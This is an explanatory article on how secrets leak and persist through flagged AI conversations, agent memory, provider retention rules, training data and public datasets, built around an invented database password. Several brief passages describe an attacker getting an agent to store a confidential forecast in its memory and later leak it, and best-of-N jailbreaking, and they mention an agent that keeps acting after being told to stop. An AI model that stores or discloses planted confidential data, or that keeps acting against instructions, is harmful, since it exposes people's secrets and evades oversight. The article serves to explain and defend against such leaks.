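# How leaked secrets persist in flagged conversations, agent memory and training data

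## How a flagged conversation keeps a secret in circulation

Companies that run AI systems keep written records of people's conversations with those systems, and some of these records contain secrets. A user pastes a password into a chat, an employee uploads an unpublished forecast, or an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and open files on someone's behalf) finds a key in a file. Automated filters look for conversations like these, among others, and flag them for review by a person or another program. Flagging leaves the secret in the record and often causes the record to be sent to other places, from some of which the secret can resurface.

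A secret is information that someone ought not to have or ought not to pass on, such as a password or other credential, a private fact, or a confidential document or result. A flag is a mark that a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), a person or the AI system itself puts on a conversation to call attention to it. A transcript is the stored text of a conversation, and human or automated reviewers take flagged transcripts from the review queue. Agent memory is text that a system keeps outside the model and gives back to it in later sessions. A derived copy is anything made from the original record that may still contain the secret, such as a summary, a report, a training example or an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, which a program can use to find similar passages. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model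 on a smaller, chosen dataset.

A secret can leak without anyone trying to steal it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of add-on packages for agents, defines credential leakage as the exposure of authentication material to any recipient or channel that the package neither declares nor needs for its stated purpose. This definition covers accidental leaks, such as a developer logging a key by mistake, as well as leaks by malicious packages.

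### Secrets that can and cannot be revoked

Passwords and API keys (the strings that let programs use online services) are revocable secrets, meaning their owners can make them worthless by replacing them. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe credential exposure as a chain that ends in persistence, where a long-lived key still works for anyone who holds it, outside the session and the company it came from. Replacing the key breaks the chain at that point, even if copies remain. But somebody has to notice the exposure and replace the key, and the paper cites Meli and colleagues, who found that many credentials in public code repositories stayed valid long after their owners had published them.

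Nobody can replace a leaked diagnosis. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) makes a related distinction between "secret values", which may grant access to something, and "structural bindings", the paths, host names and email addresses that identify a person, an organisation or a project. One of its examples is a file path that ends in legal/layoff_bob.pdf. The path grants no access, but anyone who reads it learns something about Bob, and renaming the file will not undo that. Removing names is at best a partial remedy, because a chat about a diagnosis or a workplace dispute can still contain personal information with no name attached, as Tom's Guide notes in *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*.

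Some secrets cannot be revoked but lose their value over time. A leaked revenue forecast, for example, loses most of its value on the day the company publishes its results. How long the copies last matters a great deal for secrets of this kind.

### An invented example: the database password

The following case and its password are invented. An engineer asks an agent to find out why a nightly backup has stopped working. The agent opens the server's log, where the backup script has written the full command it tried to run, including the database password, Tern-4471-quay. The agent finds the fault and, as most people would want, also warns the engineer that the log exposes the password Tern-4471-quay, which somebody should change. A classifier that looks for credentials then flags the conversation.

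Nobody has attacked anything, and the password now sits in seven places.

| Place | How the password got there |
|---|---|
| Server log | The backup script wrote it |
| Tool output | The agent's software copied the log lines into the text that the model reads |
| Agent's report | The model quoted the password in its warning |
| Stored transcript | The provider saved the conversation, tool output and report together |
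| Memory summary | A program condensed the session into a note for later use: backup fault found, password Tern-4471-quay exposed, engineer to change it |
| Review ticket | The flagging system attached the passage that had set off the classifier |
| Candidate training set | The team that maintains the classifier exported flagged conversations as possible examples for its next round of fine-tuning |

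Of the seven copies, only the log existed before the agent started work. The agent could have cited the log line without quoting it, which would have kept the password out of the report but not out of the tool output. A differently built summariser might have dropped the password and kept the gist. The training set is only a candidate, since nobody has trained anything on it yet. The engineer can reach the log and perhaps the memory note, but the provider or the review team holds most of the other copies.

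If the engineer changes the password that afternoon, all seven copies become harmless, provided that no other system accepts the old password. If the log line contained a patient's diagnosis instead, every copy would remain sensitive, and the only remedy would be to find and delete them all.

Xia and Park describe a real case that closely resembles the beginning of the story. In a local audit of agent session logs, they report a debugging command that had listed a running program with its full command line, which contained a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as a fallback value. The agent's software appended this output to the transcript, so the key was sent to the model provider and remained in the transcript through later turns. A scanner that looks for simple assignments, a label followed by a value, can easily miss a key in that position. Checking what the user typed would not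 have caught the key either, because it came from the command's output.

Seven may well be too low a count. Kenney and colleagues list model context, conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages as places where a single exposure can duplicate a credential. If the engineer had asked for a repaired backup script, the agent might have written the password into that too. They based their list on reasoning about how such systems work and did not count copies in a running one. They also work for a company that makes a credential vault, a service that attaches the key to a request outside the agent's view. In their own test of the vault, all sixteen checks gave the expected result. For instance, an authenticated request to the code-hosting site GitHub succeeded while the agent's environment contained no key. Such a vault prevents copies of the credentials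 an agent needs for its work, but it does not protect a password that an old script has already left in a log. It also cannot hide a diagnosis from an agent that is reading the patient's file.

### Return through context and return through weights

A language model can repeat a secret from either its context or its weights. The context is the text the model is processing at that moment. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next.

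A secret can return through a model's context if it is in a stored text and a program fetches that text. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on long-term memory in language models, describes the simplest case. A user's memory is a set of statements, M = {m₁, …, mₙ}. When the user opens a new session and asks a question q, the system places q after M to form the prompt p = [M ∥ q], and the model answers from p. If one of the statements contains the password Tern-4471-quay, the password is in the prompt whatever the user asks. Other systems fetch only part of the memory. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, study a design that compares the embedding of the question with those of the stored passages and retrieves the nearest few. In that design, the password would return when somebody asks about the database, but probably not in a conversation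 about holiday dates.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a test scenario in which an attacker gets an agent to save a confidential internal forecast, including the revised revenue of a project called Atlas, to its persistent memory. Three days later, a user asks the same agent for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the note and includes the forecast in the report. A filter that examined only the user's request would find nothing suspicious, because the request was ordinary.

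Private facts return in the same way without an attacker. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* describes how Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer, told a chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. The chatbot then brought up the divorce when he asked about his schedule and when he complained about a day at work, and he says it continued after he objected. The article also warns that, on a shared account, a chatbot may use one person's facts in an answer to another.

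A secret can return through a model's weights only if someone trains the model on text that contains it. Suppose the team in the invented example fine-tunes a language model on the flagged conversations. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each next piece of text, given the pieces before it. It does this by lowering the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the positions t whose text the model is learning to predict. If the password is at some of those positions, training raises the probability of Tern-4471-quay after words like "the database password". If that probability rises enough, the model can complete the phrase with no note in its context and no access to the log. This is memorization, the storing of particular training text in the weights so that someone can recover it. Training doesn't always cause memorization, and experiments are needed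 to measure how often it does. A classifier that outputs only a score cannot print a password, although someone may still be able to tell from its scores that a certain text was among its training examples.

The two routes call for different remedies. An operator who suspects that Tern-4471-quay is in a memory store can search for the string and delete every record that contains it. Weights can't be searched this way, because a memorized password would be spread over many numbers that also serve other purposes. A tester can only prompt the model and see whether the password appears. If it appears, the model has memorized it, but if it doesn't, a different prompt might still have produced it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of persistent state in agents, notes that nobody can delete a fact from a weight matrix the way they can delete a row from a database.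 The survey found no work on memory held in weights that traces a behaviour to the update that caused it and reverses only that update. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states the practical consequence in its consumer terms: a chat that a user deletes will not be used in future training, but the data stay in models the company has already trained.

Stored text is the easier of the two to clean up, provided someone knows where all of it is. Ding and colleagues find that memory systems commonly delete a record in one place but keep the copies derived from it. Chen and colleagues measured the effect by planting made-up secrets, called canaries, in chat histories. With memories condensed to key facts, questioning the agent recovered the canary from the summaries in about a fifth of cases, both before and after the experimenters deleted the raw record. When deletion also covered the summaries,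 the figure fell to zero, in a test of 50 histories per setting. In its guidance on memory, OpenAI likewise tells ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, and that anyone who wants a fact gone should also check the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps.

That advice works only if users know what the system has saved. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries in which the system had added 96 per cent without telling users or getting their authorisation. An exact search also finds only exact copies. It would miss "The password is the seabird, then 4471, then the dock", as well as an embedding, which contains no words.

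### Why a flag can lengthen a secret's life

A provider loses little by deleting most conversations once they are over, but it has reasons to keep a flagged one. Reviewers need the text to judge whether the flag was right. The provider may need it as evidence if the user disputes a decision, and the people who maintain the classifier want examples of its successes and mistakes. Keeping the text for these purposes also keeps any secret it contains.

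Providers' published terms support this. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat that a user deletes is removed from the company's storage within 30 days, but one that its safety systems have flagged as a breach of its usage policy may be kept for up to two years. A password in a chat does not obviously breach that policy, so the longer period need not apply to the engineer's conversation, but it does apply to any secrets in chats that are flagged. Google (2025) told users of its Gemini apps that conversations seen by human reviewers would remain after the user deleted them, because the company stores them separately and without a connection to the account. This separation protects the user's identity, but it also removes the link that a deletion request would follow and leaves any password as readable as before.

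A flag can also turn a conversation into training material. In an archived version of its privacy policy, Anthropic reserves the right to use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of misuse, including by training, as an exception to its general promise not to train on users' inputs. Such training could copy a secret from a conversation that someone can delete into model weights, which nobody can search. The clause permits this training but is not evidence that a secret has ever entered a model's weights this way.

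Review also shows the conversation to more people, sometimes with additional information about the user. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, which draws on an investigation by the news site 404 Media, reports that contractors who grade ChatGPT's answers receive a "user memories summary" along with the conversation. It also reports that OpenAI conceded its filters may let some personal data through. This grading is separate from safety review, but any review that attaches such a summary can show a reviewer a private fact that the conversation never mentioned.

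A classifier that is good at finding secrets also concentrates them in the review queue. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in a thousand contains a credential, and that the classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it flags 900 that contain a credential and 999 that do not. Almost half of the queue then contains a secret, compared with 0.1% of all conversations. A thief or a training run that draws on the queue therefore gets far more secrets than one that draws on the same number of ordinary conversations.

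Without the flag, though, the engineer might have skimmed past the warning, and the password would have kept working for anyone who could read the log. Flagging a revocable secret is usually worthwhile because, although it makes a few more copies, it also prompts the change that makes every copy useless. A diagnosis can't be revoked, so flagging it only adds copies, unless the reviewer who opens the ticket also removes it from the record.

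Providers' published rules show what they allow themselves to keep. Counts and incidents from real systems show that secrets end up in logs and datasets, but seldom how often. Experiments on memory and training measure how often a planted secret reappears under conditions the experimenters chose. Theoretical results set limits on what a trained model can reveal, under certain assumptions. Tests of redaction measure how many secrets a filter removes before a record is stored, and how much useful text it removes with them.

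## What providers' rules and the law say about flagged records

AI companies publish rules on how long they keep conversations, usually in help pages and privacy policies. Most of these rules let a company keep a flagged conversation much longer than an ordinary one and use it for purposes that the user has refused. Some laws require companies to delete these records, and others require companies to keep them.

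### Anthropic's consumer products

When a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days, but it may keep a flagged chat for up to two years. It may keep the classifier's scores for up to seven years, but these are only numbers, so they don't preserve a password.

Anthropic keeps feedback for five years. When a user rates an answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic may store the entire conversation along with the rating. If a user clicks thumbs-down because Claude repeated a password, Anthropic may therefore keep that password for five years, instead of until 30 days after the user deletes the conversation.

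Users can also let Anthropic train its models on their chats. The company may then keep the chats in its training systems for up to five years in de-identified form, without the link to the user's account. This five-year period was part of a revision that took effect in October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Anthropic says in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that it uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, though it gives no figures for how much they catch. Users who change their minds can keep their chats out of future training, but Anthropic does not remove them from a training run that has already started.

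Turning off the training setting does not exempt flagged conversations. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the company may still use conversations flagged by its safety classifiers to improve its internal safety models, detect harmful content, enforce its policies or advance its safety research. In its privacy policy, Anthropic states more firmly that it "will" use flagged conversations for model improvement even if the user has opted out. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared the version that took effect on 8 July 2026 with its predecessor, and both contain this statement.

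This exception is older than the opt-out. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* already contained it, when the company did not otherwise train on users' chats by default. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the change of August 2025, after which Anthropic could train on consumer chats unless the user objected. The rule for flagged chats stayed much the same.

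Under the July 2026 text, Anthropic separates a flagged conversation from the user's ID before training on it, but may reconnect the two to enforce its terms. The models it trains on these conversations include classifiers and "generative models", and a generative model could in principle write out a memorized password.

The July version also slightly widened the clause, from content flagged for potentially violating the usage policy to content flagged "for harmful content" or for potentially violating any of the company's policies. The wording may have changed again since, as ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists a further revision on 12 September 2026 that added eleven sentences and modified two.

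### The end of zero retention for Anthropic's most capable models

Business customers have had different terms. Companies use Anthropic's API to build the model into their own software. By default, Anthropic deletes API data within 30 days of receipt, but it keeps flagged text for the same two years and scores for the same seven, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Some customers had negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering.

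On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew the zero-retention option for what it calls covered models (initially Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5). Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps every prompt and output of these models for 30 days, including those from customers who use the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A customer can keep zero retention in a workspace that uses only older models. After 30 days the company automatically deletes the data unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

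The same document limits who may read the stored text. By default, nobody at Anthropic can. Only a small group of approved reviewers can get access, and only through a controlled path, such as after an automated flag. A log records each access, and reviewers cannot suppress or alter it. These protections are probably stronger than those of most review queues, but a flag can still let a reviewer read a secret, and the log only records that this happened. If a prompt contains a database password and nothing flags it, only software processes the password for 30 days.

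Anthropic softened the rule within three months. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the retained data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of the traffic and send any flag directly to the customer, whose staff review it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that no human review by the company's employees is required. The news site The Stack reported that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, though under their own retention policies.

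The list of covered models had grown to six by November 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the 30 days as a minimum, followed by automatic deletion. Until the new arrangement is ready, eligible customers can again use zero retention with the Fable models for their internal applications. Anthropic may change or withdraw this option.

### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, committed the company to keep offering zero retention on its most capable models to eligible API customers. It also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day retention.

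The system looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays either on the customer's own infrastructure or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When it finds a risk, OpenAI receives a signal giving the category and severity of the activity, but its staff still do not see the text. Zero retention in this sense means that the provider keeps no readable copy. The content must still be stored somewhere so that the software can compare new requests with earlier ones. As an exception, OpenAI retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting.

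OpenAI's rule for ordinary ChatGPT accounts resembles Anthropic's. In *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its other help pages, OpenAI promises to delete chats within 30 days of a user's request, unless security or legal obligations require it to keep them longer. It also makes an exception for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. ConductAtlas summarises the default retention period for API data as no more than 30 days, "except for safety purposes". None of these statements gives a time limit for the safety exception, so a ChatGPT user cannot work out from them when a flagged password would be deleted.

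In 2025, Google's notice for its Gemini apps set a default retention period of 18 months for ordinary chats and up to three years for chats that human reviewers had seen. In 2024, Microsoft's documentation for its Azure OpenAI service described storing prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Authorised employees could examine flagged items from secured workstations with a manager's time-limited approval, and customers could apply to turn off the storage and human review. Both companies may have changed these terms since.

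| Provider and product | Ordinary record | Flagged or reviewed record | Training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer plans (2026) | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years | Flagged text may train internal safety models despite an opt-out |
| Anthropic, API (2026) | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years | Only with the customer's explicit permission |
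| Anthropic, covered models (from June 2026) | At least 30 days, then automatic deletion | Longer if flagged or legally required | Only with a business customer's explicit permission |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT consumer plans | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons | User controls the training setting |
| OpenAI, API default | Up to 30 days | Longer for safety purposes | Only if the customer opts in |
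| OpenAI, API with zero retention (2026) | No storage by OpenAI after the request | Possible child-abuse images kept for review and reporting | Only if the customer opts in |
| Google, Gemini apps (2025) | 18 months by default | Up to 3 years if a human has reviewed it | Google may use reviewed chats to improve its services |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI (2024) | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring | Same period, with access for authorised staff | Only with the customer's permission |

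The periods in the table are not quite comparable. Anthropic's two years apply to text that software has flagged. Google's three years apply to text that a person has read, which can include conversations a reviewer saw only as part of a sample.

### One password, unflagged and flagged

Anthropic's consumer terms are specific enough to trace what happens to a single secret. Suppose a user pastes the invented password from the earlier example, Tern-4471-quay, into a chat and asks for help testing a login page. The user has training switched off, deletes the chat that evening and changes the password the next morning. The chat may go unflagged, or a safety classifier may wrongly flag the request as an attempt to break into someone else's site.

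| Time | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same evening | The chat disappears from the user's history | The chat disappears from the user's history |
| Next day | The new password makes every copy worthless | The new password makes every copy worthless |
| Day 30 | Anthropic's deadline for deleting the text | Anthropic may still hold the text, and reviewers may read it |
| Up to 2 years | No copy left, unless the law or a dispute requires one | Deadline for deleting the text |
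| Up to 7 years | No score from a flag | Deadline for deleting the scores, which do not contain the password |
| No fixed end | No training on the chat | Any safety model trained on the text remains in use for as long as the company wants |

For this user the flag makes almost no difference, because the password worked for less than a day. If the user had never changed it, the flag would have extended the exposure from 30 days to as much as two years. If the secret were a sales forecast due to be published in 60 days, the unflagged copy would be deleted halfway through the sensitive period, but the flagged copy would outlast it. For a diagnosis, the retention limit is the only protection in the terms, and training may have copied the text before it is deleted.

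The ordinary 30-day deletion period also starts only when the user deletes the chat. If the user forgets to delete it, the password stays in the account indefinitely, whether or not the chat was flagged.

### The argument over long and short retention

Anthropic keeps text mainly because some attacks can't be seen in any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get past the model's safeguards. Each variation may look like no more than a clumsy question on its own. Anthropic makes the same argument about espionage and data-extortion campaigns, whose operators can divide the work among many sessions and accounts. OpenAI agrees, and adds the case of an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop, which a system can recognise only if it has the earlier instruction.

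How long a provider must keep records to detect misuse depends on the attack. A system that keeps records for one day can detect someone who sends 500 variations in an afternoon. Someone who sends one request every ten days leaves only three or four in a 30-day window, and a longer window would capture more. Anthropic reports "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse in the months before September 2026, including the theft of business customers' credentials, but its announcement doesn't give the number of attacks that only the retained data revealed. The argument for keeping records is sound, but it doesn't show that 30 days is the right period.

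Investigations and appeals are another reason to keep the original. The user in the timeline, who was testing their own login page, would want someone to read it before the company closes the account. Anthropic notes that people who review flags help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms.

The argument for deletion is that nobody can steal, subpoena or misuse a record that doesn't exist. The number of records in a store equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the number of days the company keeps each one. If 1,000 conversations are flagged each day, a thief who gets in once can take 30,000 of them under a 30-day limit, or 730,000 under a two-year limit.

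Anthropic's customers raised practical objections too. Many must follow rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and those rules don't allow outside reviewers. A bank or hospital that lets another company store its data must also notify its own customers and revise its contracts. Anthropic says it discussed these problems with more than 100 customers. Its decision to change the June rule suggests these problems were serious, although the endorsements in the announcement come from firms it chose to quote.

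Both sides can accept automated comparison of recent requests, but they disagree about whether the provider itself must hold text that its staff can read. The two companies' newer systems suggest that it often doesn't have to, if the customer stores the text and software does the comparing. This works best when the customer is an established firm that wants to catch a thief using its account, and less well when the customer is the attacker. OpenAI lets customers decide whether to share content in an appeal or investigation, and an attacker would presumably decline. The provider could still act on the signal, but nobody outside the attacker's own company could check it against the text. Neither system is meant for people on consumer plans, who have no cloud account in which to keep such records.

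The need to compare requests justifies keeping all traffic for a short time, but it does little to justify keeping a flagged conversation for two years, because the comparison has already been made. Enforcement and appeals have to justify the longer period, and they seldom require the secret itself. A reviewer checking whether somebody was attacking a login page has to read the request, but would learn nothing more from seeing the password Tern-4471-quay in it. The provider could remove the password and keep the rest for the full two years if it had a filter good enough to find passwords. An investigation into stolen credentials is harder, because the investigator may need to know which credential the thief used. Even then, the provider could replace the password with a keyed fingerprint, a short code computed from the secret with a separate key, and use that to check for a match.

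### Laws on deleting and keeping

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed period, so a provider that keeps flagged text for two years must be able to justify that period by what it does with the text. A purpose that needs only the text's score would not justify keeping the text itself.

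Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs it. There are exceptions, including for legal obligations under EU or national law and the defence of legal claims. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to respond to GDPR requests within one calendar month, or up to three for complex cases, though it won't always erase the data.

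A de-identified conversation may still fall under the GDPR, which treats data as personal if someone can connect them to an individual using additional information. Anthropic reserves the ability to re-identify flagged conversations, so they probably remain personal data for as long as it can do so. The GDPR protects people rather than business secrets, so it covers a database password or an unpublished forecast only if something ties it to a person, such as the account of the user who pasted it.

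The right to erasure belongs to the person the data describes, who may not be the user. If a manager pastes an employee's diagnosis into a chat, the employee can't delete the chat from the manager's account and may never learn of it. The employee can write to the provider, but training makes the request hard to fulfil. Anthropic says it does not link personal data in its training material to specific individuals, which limits its ability to find one person's data. It asks people who complain about an answer for details such as a screenshot or the prompt, and it may decline a request if it has a lawful reason.

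The EU's AI Act, by contrast, will require some companies to keep records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess credit, to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Ordinary chatbots are not usually high-risk systems, and even high-risk systems can log events without keeping transcripts. For example, a company can record that its software ranked an application at 10:14 without storing the applicant's medical history.

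United States law requires online providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Since 2024, they must preserve the contents of the report for one year, up from 90 days. They must also preserve reasonably accessible files that give context to the reported material, so a private fact about somebody else in the same conversation can stay in the record. This preservation duty explains why OpenAI's zero retention has an exception for flagged images.

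### The New York Times order

A court can also suspend a provider's deletion rules. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might contain evidence of the model reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. TechSpot's *OpenAI warns ChatGPT logs will be retained "indefinitely," blames court order* reported that the order covered data normally kept for 30 days and that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, called the publishers' demand excessive.

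A court order in a dispute over newspaper articles required OpenAI to keep conversations whether or not they had been flagged. A password pasted into a temporary chat on 1 June 2025 therefore stayed in storage, although OpenAI had intended to delete such chats within weeks. Customers with zero data retention were outside the order because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve, which makes this the best real example of the argument for deletion.

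OpenAI's obligation to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement that the judge approved in October. OpenAI returned to its ordinary deletion periods for new chats but had to keep the data it had already preserved under the order. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details, and in January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision. Removing names and addresses reduces the harm, but someone may still recognise a confidential plan from its content.

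The episode also shows the limits of relying on published retention periods. VentureBeat described the anger of users who learned in June that OpenAI had been preserving deleted and temporary chats since mid-May. During those weeks, deleted chats still disappeared from users' histories, just as they would have if OpenAI had been erasing them. OpenAI's terms did say it might keep data for legal reasons, so the practice did not contradict them, but users could not tell from the terms that this exception had come to cover nearly everyone.

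A retention policy is a company's promise, and outsiders have almost no way to check whether the company deletes data on day 30 or day 90, whether it deletes every backup copy, or whether it keeps records for the full two years it allows itself. A promise to delete a conversation also may not cover a summary made from it.

Anthropic lets eligible business customers manage their own encryption keys, which free accounts don't offer, and see logs of who has accessed their data. If a customer destroys its key, everything encrypted under it becomes unreadable even if the provider never deletes the files, provided that no copy exists outside the encrypted store.

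## Secrets found in real datasets and logs, and incidents that exposed them

A retention rule sets how long a company may keep a record. Researchers have to search real data to find out how many records contain a secret and whether the secret still works. They can search for credentials on a large scale because many keys follow a recognisable pattern and a program can test a key by trying to log in with it. The resulting counts leave out almost all private facts, because a fact such as a medical diagnosis has no fixed pattern and can't be tested with a login.

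### Working credentials in Common Crawl

Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages that language model developers often use as training data. Truffle Security, which sells software for finding secrets, searched the December 2024 archive and found 11,908 credentials that still worked. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that these credentials appeared on 2.76 million of the archive's 2.67 billion pages, about one in a thousand.

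The company's scanner, TruffleHog, looks for strings that resemble a known type of credential, then tries each one on the service it belongs to. Leon counts only credentials that the service accepted, which excludes expired keys, placeholders and anything the scanner can't try. For example, the invented password Tern-4471-quay would be excluded if the database accepted connections only from inside the company. Leon says unverified strings resembling secrets were far more common than working ones. Training treats both alike because a model can't check whether a key works.

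Most of the credentials (63%) appeared on more than one page. In the most extreme case, one key for Walk Score, a service that rates how walkable a neighbourhood is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Some of this repetition occurs because certain web developers use one key on all their clients' sites. Models memorise repeated text more readily, but a password in a flagged conversation normally has only a few copies. The archive is therefore a poor guide to whether a model would memorise that password.

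Truffle Security had no access to the training data of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company mentioned in the article's title. Leon relies on the fact that DeepSeek trains on Common Crawl. AI developers usually filter web pages before training on them, and their filters may have removed some of these credentials.

### Credentials in public code and work tools

In its *State of Secrets Sprawl* report of March 2026, GitGuardian, another company that sells secret scanning, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) made during 2025. That was 34% more than the year before, but the number of commits grew by 43%, so the rate fell slightly, to about 15 secrets per thousand commits.

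Kenney and colleagues warn that GitGuardian's figure for 2024 is a vendor's measurement, not a census. It depends on which credentials the detectors recognise, what counts as a secret and how the company treats duplicates. GitGuardian originally counted 23.77 million secrets for 2024, but its next annual report gives growth of 34% to 28.65 million, which implies a 2024 total of only about 21.4 million. The company presumably recounted 2024 under different rules, which would have removed about a tenth of the original total.

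Many detected secrets also fail a login test. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. The others may still be harmful. The company estimates that a security team that dealt only with credentials it could verify automatically would miss 46% of the critical ones.

*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a public benchmark drawn from 818 GitHub repositories. Researchers searched the repositories with pattern rules and found 97,479 candidate secrets. They then read each candidate with its surrounding code and accepted 15,084 as real. Most of the rest were dummy passwords, placeholders and similar strings. For these repositories, pattern rules alone would therefore have counted more than six times as many secrets as the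 manual review did.

*Your Space is My Zone* (2026), an academic study of applications on sites that host AI models, found 2,934 different tokens (strings that grant access) in the source code of 3,209 applications on Hugging Face. Hugging Face already scans for secrets with TruffleHog, so these tokens had got past that filter. In one case, the AI company Replicate had left an access token for its official account in a container image, a packaged copy of software that other developers can build on. The same token was also in the images of 76 other applications.

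Credentials also accumulate in the tools people use to discuss work. About 28% of the incidents in GitGuardian's data began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as the messaging service Slack and the ticketing system Jira. These incidents were 13 percentage points more likely to be critical than leaks found only in code. GitGuardian attributes this to people pasting credentials into messages and tickets during urgent repairs, when a colleague needs access quickly. The review ticket in the invented example is similar, although a program wrote the password into it.

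### How long a leaked credential keeps working

GitGuardian has twice retested a group of credentials that it confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

This result matters for flagged records, which Anthropic may keep for up to two years on its consumer plans. Suppose a review queue contains 900 conversations, each with a working credential, and the credentials last as long as the ones on GitHub. After two years, over 600 of the credentials would still work, so anyone who stole the queue the day before its scheduled deletion would get mostly usable keys.

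The comparison is rough, and it could be wrong in either direction. GitGuardian's group contained only credentials that worked when the company first tested them, so the survival rate for all leaked credentials, including those already replaced by then, must be lower. But GitGuardian also sends automated alerts to people whose keys it finds in public code (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025), while a user whose password is in a provider's review queue may never receive one. Meli and colleagues also found many credentials still valid long after publication, but their study does not show how flagged ones compare.

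A member of xAI's technical staff left a key for the company's API in a GitHub repository. The key gave access to language models that, according to KrebsOnSecurity, appeared to be custom-made for working with internal data from Musk's companies, including SpaceX and Tesla. xAI could revoke the key, but it could not take back anything an outsider had already learned from the models.

To revoke a credential, its owner normally creates a new one, installs it in every program that needs it and then tells the service to refuse the old one. Only the last step makes the leaked copies useless. If an engineer puts a new password in the backup script but leaves the old one active, the seven copies still work. Owners have a reason to hesitate, because a forgotten program may still depend on the old credential. If Walk Score cancelled the key on those 1,871 subdomains, whatever the key supports would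 stop working on all of them until somebody updated the pages.

The people who find a leak usually can't revoke the credential themselves. Truffle Security would have had to contact roughly 12,000 website owners, many of whom probably didn't know what an API key was, and its emails might have looked like spam. It instead contacted the companies that had issued the largest numbers of leaked keys, and together they revoked or replaced several thousand without anyone having to find or edit the pages where the keys appeared. An AI provider that finds a credential in a flagged conversation can similarly tell the user or, for some kinds of key, the company that issued it.

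### Session histories kept by coding agents

Public code contains what developers chose to publish, sometimes including secrets they hadn't noticed, but coding agents record much more. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that the program saves everything that passes through a tool, including file contents and command output, to a transcript on the user's disk. The transcripts are unencrypted plain text, and only the operating system's file permissions protect them. If the engineer in the invented example had used Claude Code, the log line with Tern-4471-quay would also have been saved on the engineer's own machine, making an eighth copy.

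According to GitHub, the command-line version of its Copilot agent saves a complete record of each session on the user's machine and copies part of it into a local database. By default it also uploads session data to the user's GitHub account, though for business customers an administrator must first allow this. Other people can't see the uploaded sessions unless the user shares them. When the user asks about past work, Copilot may send old prompts and answers to the model again, so a password from one session can enter the context of another.

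Each of these copies has its own route to deletion.

| Copy | What removes it |
|---|---|
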